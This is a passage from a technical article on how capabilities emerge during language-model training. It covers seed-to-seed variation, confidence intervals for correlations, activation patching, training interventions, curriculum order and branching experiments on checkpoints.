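The paper includes no independent confirmation of these forecasts. Howe is its only author, scored all the tests himself and registered his predictions in his own public repository instead of with a third party. The time-stamped predictions make it harder to adjust a rule after seeing the results, but they can't replace a replication by someone else. A replication should be affordable, because Howe released his code and data and did the work on a single consumer graphics card. The evidence so far covers one capability with a known precursor,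 mostly in very small models.

### How orders can agree while dates vary

The alarm came before induction in every one of Howe's runs, but the timing varied between runs. In the slowest run, the alarm came at step 6,275 or later, more than 600 steps after induction had appeared in the fastest run.

The same can happen with many tasks. Measure emergence times $\tau_{sj}$ in doublings of training, and suppose that

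$$\log_2 \tau_{sj} = \mu_j + a_s + \varepsilon_{sj}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the usual time for task $j$, $a_s$ makes one run faster or slower at everything, and $\varepsilon_{sj}$ is luck specific to one task in one run. A change in $a_s$ moves every date but leaves the order alone. If the usual times of two tasks are $\Delta$ doublings apart and $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, the chance that they emerge in the opposite order is

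$$P(\text{swap}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Suppose the usual times have a standard deviation of two doublings across tasks, and $a_s$ and $\varepsilon_{sj}$ each have a standard deviation of half a doubling. The log emergence times of two runs then correlate at $4/(4 + 0.25) = 0.94$, but a single task's emergence time can easily range from 0.4 to 2.6 times its usual value. Two tasks whose usual times are 19% apart swap order in 36% of runs, compared with 8% if one usually takes twice as long as the other and 0.2% if it takes four times as long. Models can therefore agree closely on the order of many tasks even if tasks with similar usual times often swap.

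Widely spaced checkpoints hide such swaps. The implicit curriculum study had 91 tasks and about 20 checkpoints, so several tasks often had to share an emergence time. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) followed attention to the previous token in nine seeds at each of four Pythia sizes. The curves of same-sized runs had an average correlation of 0.99, although the heads formed in different layers. But 12 of the 16 checkpoints were from step 1,000 or earlier, so a head that formed at step 1,500 in one run and step 9,000 in another would have looked the same in both.

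Baherwani and colleagues observed swaps directly in an artificial task. They trained small transformers to calculate 16 outputs, each from three of 16 input bits, and runs with different seeds learned the outputs in different orders. The outputs should be about equally hard because they all depend on the same number of inputs, and the model above predicts frequent swaps when $\Delta$ is near zero. This result doesn't show how often ordinary language tasks swap.

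To find out whether the order in which tasks emerge changes between seeds, researchers would need many tasks, several seeds and closely spaced checkpoints. *Start Making Sense(s)* tested nine seeds of the smallest Pythia model at all 154 checkpoints, but it concentrated on how models handle ambiguous words. Researchers could run the simple tasks from the implicit curriculum study on every checkpoint of the ten 410-million-parameter PolyPythias runs, leaving out tasks that a run never learns. Because test noise can also reverse the order of two tasks, they could split each task's items in half and count a swap only if it appears in both halves. They would still miss swaps between steps 1,000 and 2,000, because there are no checkpoints between those steps.

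Ten seeds would still be too few to reliably establish the usual order of any one pair of tasks. If task A emerged before task B in eight of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be 44% to 97%, which includes 50%. Researchers would have to combine many pairs of tasks whose usual emergence times differ by similar amounts.

### What ten seeds can show about a correlation

Correlations across seeds have the same problem. The usual way to calculate an interval for a correlation is the Fisher transformation, $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent runs. For an observed correlation of 0.5 and ten seeds, the 95% interval on the transformed scale is

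$$0.549 \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{7}} = -0.19 \text{ to } 1.29.$$

Transforming back gives an interval from −0.19 to 0.86. Two capabilities that correlate at 0.5 across ten seeds could therefore have a true correlation that is slightly negative, zero or strongly positive.

| Seeds | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.07 to 0.77 |
| 50 | 0.26 to 0.68 |
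| 200 | 0.39 to 0.60 |

More checkpoints from the same ten runs can only reduce test noise. It's more useful to combine model sizes by calculating the correlation within each size and averaging the five transformed values. If all five correlations were 0.5 and the true correlation were the same at every size, the interval would narrow to 0.21 to 0.71. Calculating one correlation across all 50 runs would bring back the effect of size.

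The intervals also assume roughly normal scores, and one failed run is enough to break that assumption. Suppose two scores are unrelated across ten runs and each score has a standard deviation of 1 point, but one run then loses 6 points on both. The expected variance of each score rises from about 1 to 4.24 and their covariance rises from 0 to 3.24, which gives a correlation of about 0.76. A strong correlation across the 410-million-parameter runs could also come mostly from the two outliers. Such a correlation would show that a training failure can damage several capabilities at once, but not that the capabilities vary together among runs that trained normally.

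## What experiments on checkpoints can show

Two task scores can rise together across checkpoints, or across seeds, even if neither capability contributes to the other. To find out whether one does, researchers have to intervene. They can replace part of a checkpoint's internal computation to test what the checkpoint lacks for a particular task. They can change how training continues to test what a capability depends on to develop. Or they can give every checkpoint the same brief fine-tuning to test what each one can learn with little further training.

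### Moving attention patterns to an earlier checkpoint

Baherwani and colleagues changed the internal computation of Pythia models to find out what happens when a capability emerges. They used ten seeds at each of the five PolyPythias sizes. Each test was a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt contained a string and then the same string without its last token, which the model had to supply. In the other tests, the model completed a word that had appeared earlier, continued a numbered list, or ended a sentence with the correct one of two names.

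A capability counted as emerged at the first checkpoint where the correct token was the most probable. All ten runs at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to copy. In every run that learned to copy, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints.

Baherwani's group suspected that attention caused the jump. An attention head calculates an attention pattern $S$, a table of weights for how much each token draws on each earlier one. It then uses these weights to mix the tokens' value vectors $V$, so its output is $SV$. The group ran the prompt through the first successful checkpoint and recorded the pattern $S'$ for each head. They then ran the same prompt through the checkpoint before it, with one head's output changed to $S'V$ and everything else left as it was. Replacing part of a model's computation in this way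 is called activation patching.

The researchers patched each head separately and ranked the heads by how much the patch raised the probability of the correct token. They excluded heads that had only shifted attention towards the first token of the prompt, a common pattern that is hard to interpret. Patching the 16 most influential heads together closed most or all of the gap between the two checkpoints, and patching fewer heads closed less of it. In the copying task, these heads included a previous-token head and a head that found the token to copy, and the model needed both.

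The size of the recovery can be written as

$$R = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{before}}}{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. If it is 2% before emergence, 80% after it and 72% in the patched model, $R$ is 0.90.

### Why recovery points to a bottleneck

A high recovery means that the earlier checkpoint lacked only the right attention patterns for that prompt. Its value vectors and later layers could already produce the right token once the heads attended to the right places.

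The patch may still have supplied the result of many separate changes, because a head's attention pattern depends on all the layers below it and the two checkpoints are usually about 2 billion tokens apart. In the copying task, the pattern indicates where the answer is, so the patch supplies part of the solution. Sixteen heads are also a large share of the total in a small model, such as the 70-million-parameter Pythia, which has 48. The researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt, so a stricter test would patch them on new prompts and compare the effect with that of patching 16 other heads.

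Baherwani's group checked whether different copying prompts depend on the same heads. In seven runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the 16 most influential heads for one prompt shared between 2 and 10 members with the 16 for another. The average overlap was about 6 heads, compared with about 1.5 expected by chance. Copying therefore has a partly shared mechanism, but on average more than half of the influential heads differed between prompts.

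Recovery doesn't show that learning these patterns causes other capabilities to develop. The patch lasts for one prompt and leaves the weights unchanged, so it can't show how later training would have gone. If patching the copying heads improved a model's answers to arithmetic problems, researchers would know that arithmetic can use those heads, but not whether a model that learned to copy sooner would also learn arithmetic sooner.

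The same researchers did intervene on learning in two artificial tasks whose correct attention pattern they knew. In one, a small transformer had to calculate 16 outputs, each from 8 of 16 input bits. It made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but learned the task in under 1,000 when the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the relevant bits. In the other task, each cell in a row of 512 depended on a few neighbouring cells in the previous row. The model made no progress without the bonus and learned almost immediately with it. The attention pattern was thus a bottleneck for learning as well as for answering. However, the bonus stayed in place throughout training, so the models never had to find the pattern themselves. The method also requires knowing the correct pattern in advance, which nobody does for ordinary language.

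### Suppressing a structure during training

In an older experiment, described in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened on a structure that forms naturally in language models. They trained BERT, an earlier kind of transformer that fills in masked words. Some of BERT's attention heads learn to attend from a word to its syntactic neighbours, such as from a verb to its object. In all three runs without the intervention, this structure formed abruptly between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. Soon afterwards, the models improved on BLiMP, a benchmark that tests whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair.

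That order suggests that the grammatical capability depends on the attention structure. Across seeds, however, runs with more of the structure weren't better at language tasks, which suggests the opposite. To settle the question, the researchers added a term to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{BERT}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma_{ij}.$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend syntactically on word $i$, and $\gamma_{ij}$ is the largest attention weight between words $i$ and $j$. A positive $\lambda$ penalises the structure and a negative one rewards it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and the researchers fine-tuned each model on them before testing it.

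| Training | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |

Suppression lowered the BLiMP score by 7 points, about twice the standard error of the difference. Guessing gives 50% on BLiMP, so the suppressed models kept roughly 70% of their advantage over chance. The paper's conclusion that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities is therefore too strong. The researchers also note that the models eventually developed other ways to represent some of the grammar.

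Rewarding the structure didn't improve grammar, which may explain why the two don't correlate across seeds. If a model needs only a certain amount of the structure and every ordinary run has enough, differences in the amount won't affect grammar scores. A capability can therefore depend on something that doesn't correlate with it across seeds.

### Measuring which skills speed up others

Researchers can change the training data instead of the attention patterns. Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) did this in *Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* to build a graph of which skills help a model learn others. In their first tests, they trained copies of the same checkpoint, the finished 125-million-parameter GPT-Neo model, on different mixtures of data.

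Let $L_j(j)$ be the loss on skill $j$ after a fixed number of steps on data for that skill alone, and $L_j(i,j)$ the loss after the same number of steps on an equal mixture of data for skills $i$ and $j$. The graph has an arrow from $i$ to $j$ if

$$L_j(i,j) < L_j(j).$$

This test is demanding because the mixture contains only half as much data on skill $j$. For 23 skills, the full method takes 23 training runs on single skills and 253 on pairs. To reduce the compute needed, the researchers also offer a version that trains briefly on each skill and checks which other losses fall.

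Several skills passed the test. In one artificial task, the model had to follow a chain of statements such as "b = not y" to work out the value of a variable. When training also covered the first two links of the chain, the model learned the third in 36% fewer steps than when it trained on the third alone. With real text, a model's loss on writing questions in Spanish was 4.1% lower when three quarters of its training data consisted of related tasks, such as writing questions in English, than when it trained on Spanish questions alone.

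Practicing one skill can help a model learn another even if the second doesn't logically depend on the first. In three-digit addition, practice with the tens digit helped the model learn the ones digit in 32% fewer steps, although calculating the ones digit doesn't require the tens digit. So we can't infer which practice helps from the fact that composite tasks often emerge after their parts.

The number of arrows depended heavily on how the researchers divided the data. Grouping legal texts by source gave a nearly empty graph, with 3.9% of the possible arrows. Grouping a set of instructions by type gave 97.4%, and grouping another set by task category gave 42.7%. A random division of the data would also produce a nearly complete graph, because each group would contain a bit of everything, so such a graph doesn't necessarily mean that every skill helps every other.

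The arrows run from data to skills rather than from one skill to another, so they don't establish mutualism. Training on English questions may help with Spanish ones only because both strengthen the same process, as in process overlap theory. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could train one branch on English questions first, then train it and a control branch on the same Spanish data. If the English branch starts ahead in Spanish but learns no faster afterwards, the skills probably share a process. If it also learns faster, skill in one language may be promoting growth in the other.

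### Reordering the text from the first step

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, tested the effect of changing the order of the training text while keeping the text the same. They trained Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. They trained one version of each model on the text in random order and the others on text sorted by the age at which people learn its words, by how common its words are, or by the variety of its verbs. The largest model had only the random and verb-variety versions.

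To look for phases, they fitted a five-state hidden Markov model, as in the PolyPythias study, to the 14-million-parameter runs with all four orders. The runs went through the same sequence of states but spent different amounts of time in each. For example, runs sorted by word frequency stayed longer in the second state, while those sorted by age or verb variety stayed longer in the third.

This is evidence that the order of the training text can change how fast training proceeds without changing its broad course. But the states describe the model's weights rather than its capabilities, and part of the shared sequence may come from the learning-rate schedule, as in PolyPythias. Five states are also too few to show whether two particular tasks were learned in the opposite order.

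The order of the text affected capabilities unevenly. Sorting by verb variety raised accuracy on one kind of question construction in BLiMP by about 9 points, averaged over sizes up to 410 million parameters. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on phrases such as "at most" by about 14 points. Sorting by age had no consistent effect. BLiMP has 67 such tests, so three orders give 201 comparisons, and some large differences would arise by chance. Elgaar and Amiri trained additional seeds only at the two smallest sizes.

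A small control model that received the verb-variety order in reverse lost much of the accuracy advantage, so the direction of sorting matters, not just the sorting itself. However, sorting by any of the three measures also changes when different sources appear. For instance, the frequency order puts much of the program code and technical discussion near the beginning, so the experiment can't separate the effect of easy words from the effect of early code.

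Baherwani's group also trained 160-million-parameter models briefly on artificial sequences before ordinary text, with four seeds per condition. The ability to complete a repeated word tended to emerge earlier than in models that started with ordinary text, even after counting the extra tokens, but the ability to continue a numbered list did not consistently emerge earlier. Four seeds are too few to estimate the size of this difference between the two capabilities.

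Both experiments compare runs that differ from the beginning, so they show what a training recipe does to a model, but not what would have happened to one particular checkpoint if its training had continued differently. To find that out, researchers need to branch the run by continuing training from the same checkpoint in different ways.

### A branching experiment with arithmetic and code

Suppose a checkpoint scores 40% on arithmetic and 30% on code. Researchers continue training two copies of it on the same number of tokens. The control copy gets the usual text, and the other gets arithmetic problems in place of some of that text.

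| | Arithmetic | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 40 | 30 |
| Control branch | 50 | 36 |
| Branch with added arithmetic | 65 | 37 |
| Effect of the added arithmetic | 15 | 1 |

The effect of the added data is the difference between the branches, not the gain since the starting checkpoint. Arithmetic rose by 25 points in the second branch, but 10 of those would have come from ordinary training. The added data therefore contributed 15 points to arithmetic and 1 to code.

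Both scores rose in both branches, so arithmetic and code would correlate strongly across the checkpoints in either branch. In the control branch, code gained 0.6 points for every point of arithmetic. If the arithmetic gains had caused the code gains, 15 extra points of arithmetic would have added 9 extra points of code. Code gained only 1 extra point, so in this example ordinary training improves both skills, but better arithmetic improves code very little.

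Training on code might help arithmetic a great deal even if training on arithmetic doesn't help code. A correlation between the two can't reveal this difference because it is the same in both directions. To find out, researchers would need a third branch with added code.

Researchers should also keep testing after the extra data ends, because a benefit to code may take time to appear. They could return both branches to the same ordinary text and check whether the gap between them in code widens while the gap in arithmetic stays the same or shrinks. If the gap in code never grows, they would have little reason to think that arithmetic ability promotes coding ability.

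### Why each condition needs several branches

Two branches can differ even if researchers treat them almost identically. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training*, made many pairs of branches from the same checkpoints. In each pair, they very slightly changed one branch's weights or the optimizer's running averages, and left the other branch unchanged. Both branches then trained on the same batches in the same order.

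One experiment split the training of a 77-million-parameter model into two branches at step 2,000, with weights that differed by a nominal 0.00001. After another 200 steps, the branches differed on the most probable next token in 36% of cases and on 16% of benchmark answers, but their validation loss was nearly the same. In one test of 200 questions about everyday physics, the branches gave different answers to 28 questions, but both had an accuracy of exactly 56%.

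The equal accuracy was partly luck. If each of the 28 changed answers is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, the net change has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{28} = 5.3$ questions, or 2.6 points. Two branches with no real difference in treatment could therefore end up 5 points apart on such a short test. Changing the batch order made the branches diverge even further than changing the weights did.

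In the arithmetic example, suppose that scores of branches with the same treatment have a standard deviation of 2 points, and that the researchers know this from earlier work. With $n$ branches per condition, the standard error of the effect is

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

| Branches per condition | 95% interval for the effect on arithmetic | 95% interval for the effect on code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5 to 20.5 | −4.5 to 6.5 |
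| 10 | 13.2 to 16.8 | −0.8 to 2.8 |
| 63 | 14.3 to 15.7 | 0.3 to 1.7 |

One branch of each kind is enough to establish that the added data improves arithmetic and to rule out the 9-point gain in code that the correlation suggested. It isn't enough to show whether the effect on code is positive, negative or zero. An 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 1 point would require about 63 branches per condition, and more checkpoints from the same two branches wouldn't substitute for additional branches.

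Researchers can reduce the noise by giving each treated branch and its control the same ordinary text in the same order. This helps only if the two stay close, but the branches that started at step 2,000 in the 77-million-parameter model were soon making almost unrelated updates. Matching the text would probably help more in a larger or more settled model. When Liu, Xie and colleagues continued training a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, similar perturbations changed only about 2% of its next-token predictions.

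In their experiments, disturbing the optimizer's running averages had about as much effect as disturbing the weights. This matters for branching from public checkpoints, because if a developer publishes only the weights, every branch, including the control, has to start with new averages. The branches can still be compared fairly, but the control no longer shows how the original run would have continued.

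### Fine-tuning checkpoints to test their readiness

A checkpoint's scores may not yet reflect all the progress made in training. Researchers can look for such hidden progress by giving each checkpoint the same small amount of extra training and comparing the results. *No Second Run* (SII and Xinxu AI, 2026) describes such a test for a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The team fine-tuned 23 checkpoints on 6.3 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following data, with two passes through the data for the earlier checkpoints and one for the later ones.

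Scores before fine-tuning (base scores) sometimes stayed flat while scores after fine-tuning rose.

| Stretch of training | Base score | Score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 to 7 trillion tokens | From 61.0 to 60.8 | From 65.3 to 66.8 |
| 8.1 to 11.5 trillion tokens | From 64.6 to 65.2 | From 70.5 to 72.9 |

A team that looked only at base scores might have stopped training or changed the recipe too early. The two scores also ranked checkpoints differently, with a rank correlation of 0.80 among the 13 earlier checkpoints and 0.44 among the 10 later ones.

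Even the correlation of 0.80 mostly reflects the general rise during training. The six checkpoints from 4.1 trillion tokens onwards scored higher on both measures than the seven before them. Among those six, the rank correlation between the published scores is −0.55. Six checkpoints are too few to show that the relationship is negative, but on this plateau the base score did not predict which checkpoint would do best after fine-tuning.

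The team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so small differences between neighbours may be noise. The overall rise is more convincing, because noise alone wouldn't produce such a steady one. Among the 10 later checkpoints, the score after fine-tuning has a rank correlation of 0.96 with the amount of training, compared with 0.42 for the base score.

It is less certain that the rise reflects readiness to learn. The base scores come from 22 benchmarks and the fine-tuned scores from a different set of 13. If the second set measures skills that were still improving, such as harder mathematics, the base checkpoints might have shown the same rise on those benchmarks. Testing every checkpoint on the same benchmarks before and after fine-tuning would distinguish between the two explanations.

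Fine-tuning can also teach a model something new instead of revealing what it already has. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), fine-tuned models could do tasks that otherwise emerged only in more capable models. The researchers used this to predict when a task would emerge without fine-tuning, in some cases for models with four times the training compute. The paper left open whether fine-tuning sped up a change inside the model or brought out a capability that was already there. Patching could help answer this. If the attention patterns for a task exist before fine-tuning and only their use changes, the capability was probably already present.

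The result also depends on how much fine-tuning each checkpoint receives. *No Second Run* proposes a learning curve in which the score after $N$ steps of fine-tuning is

$$s(N) = b + k\log_{10}\frac{N}{N_0},$$

where $b$ is the score after the first $N_0$ steps and $k$ is the gain from each tenfold increase. Take a checkpoint with $b = 50$ and $k = 4$, and another with $b = 46$ and $k = 10$. The first is ahead after brief fine-tuning, but the second overtakes it once both have had 4.6 times as much. The team used this curve to compare different models. Applying it to checkpoints of one run would show whether later checkpoints start higher, learn faster or both.

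### Interventions that change several things at once

Researchers can rarely change one capability and nothing else. In the arithmetic example, the second branch was also trained on less ordinary text, more digits and more text in the format of the arithmetic test. Any of these could affect the scores. Researchers could add a branch trained on the same problems with their answers shuffled, so that the answers are wrong. That branch would get the same digits and format and lose the same amount of ordinary text, but it couldn't learn correct arithmetic from the added problems. The difference between the branches with correct and shuffled answers would be a better estimate of the effect of learning arithmetic. It would still be imperfect, because the wrong answers might also damage the model's existing capabilities.

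The experiment on BERT needed a similar control. Suppressing syntactic structure made the model worse at predicting words overall and lowered its GLUE score, so its grammatical ability may have dropped partly because the whole model was weaker. Penalizing attention to the same number of unrelated words would show how much of the damage comes from restricting attention in general.

The branch trained on shuffled arithmetic answers also helps check whether the arithmetic benchmark is valid in Borsboom's causal sense. If that branch gains as much on the benchmark as the branch trained on correct answers, the benchmark is measuring familiarity with the format.

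### Effects that depend on timing

The same intervention can help a model at one point in training and harm it at another. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues suppressed the syntactic structure in BERT for only part of training. When they stopped after 3,000 steps, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model was slightly better after 100,000 steps, although the advantage faded with longer training. When they continued for much longer, the structure never formed in its usual abrupt way.

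At around step 6,000, suppressed models began to rely on another way of predicting words. Models did worse on every measure if the penalty ended during that transition than if it ended before or after. A researcher who had tried only one stopping time could have concluded that suppression is helpful, harmless or very harmful.

How far branches diverge also depends on when they are perturbed. In the 77-million-parameter model, a tiny perturbation at step 2,000 made the branches disagree on about 27% of next-token predictions 1,000 steps later, but the same perturbation at step 4,000 made them disagree on only 1% to 1.5%. The learning rate explains much of this difference. Across ten checkpoints, it had a correlation of 0.98 with the distance between the branches' updates after 200 steps. An intervention early in a run may therefore have a larger effect simply because each step changes the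 weights more.

Researchers could separate the effects of the learning rate from those of the model's stage of development by starting branches at several checkpoints and using the same learning rate in all of them. An effect that still varied across branches would depend on what the model had already learned. For example, if extra arithmetic training improved coding only after the model could follow multi-step instructions, that skill might connect arithmetic to coding.

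### From one run to models in general

Even a perfect branching experiment gives the effect in one run. Since outcomes can differ between seeds, the effect of an intervention may differ too. Let the effect in the run with seed $s$ be $\tau + u_s$, where $\tau$ is the average effect for the recipe and $u_s$ is this run's departure from it. With $M$ runs and $n$ branches per condition in each, the variance of the estimated average is

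$$\frac{\sigma_u^2}{M} + \frac{2\sigma_e^2}{Mn},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the effect between runs and $\sigma_e$ that of the scores between branches with the same treatment. More branches from one run reduce only the second term.

Suppose $\sigma_u$ is 4 points, $\sigma_e$ is 2 points, and researchers have enough compute for 100 branches. If they start all the branches from one run, 50 per condition, the standard error for the recipe's average effect is 4.0 points. If they start five per condition from each of ten runs, it is 1.3 points. The second design could use the ten 410-million-parameter PolyPythias runs and would need only modest compute. Researchers could also check whether the effect has the same sign in every run, which they can't tell from the average alone.

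Even ten runs of one recipe wouldn't show whether a result holds for other model sizes or recipes. In Elgaar and Amiri's experiment, sorting the text by verb variety helped most with the question construction in models of 14 to 70 million parameters, but it didn't help at all at 410 million.
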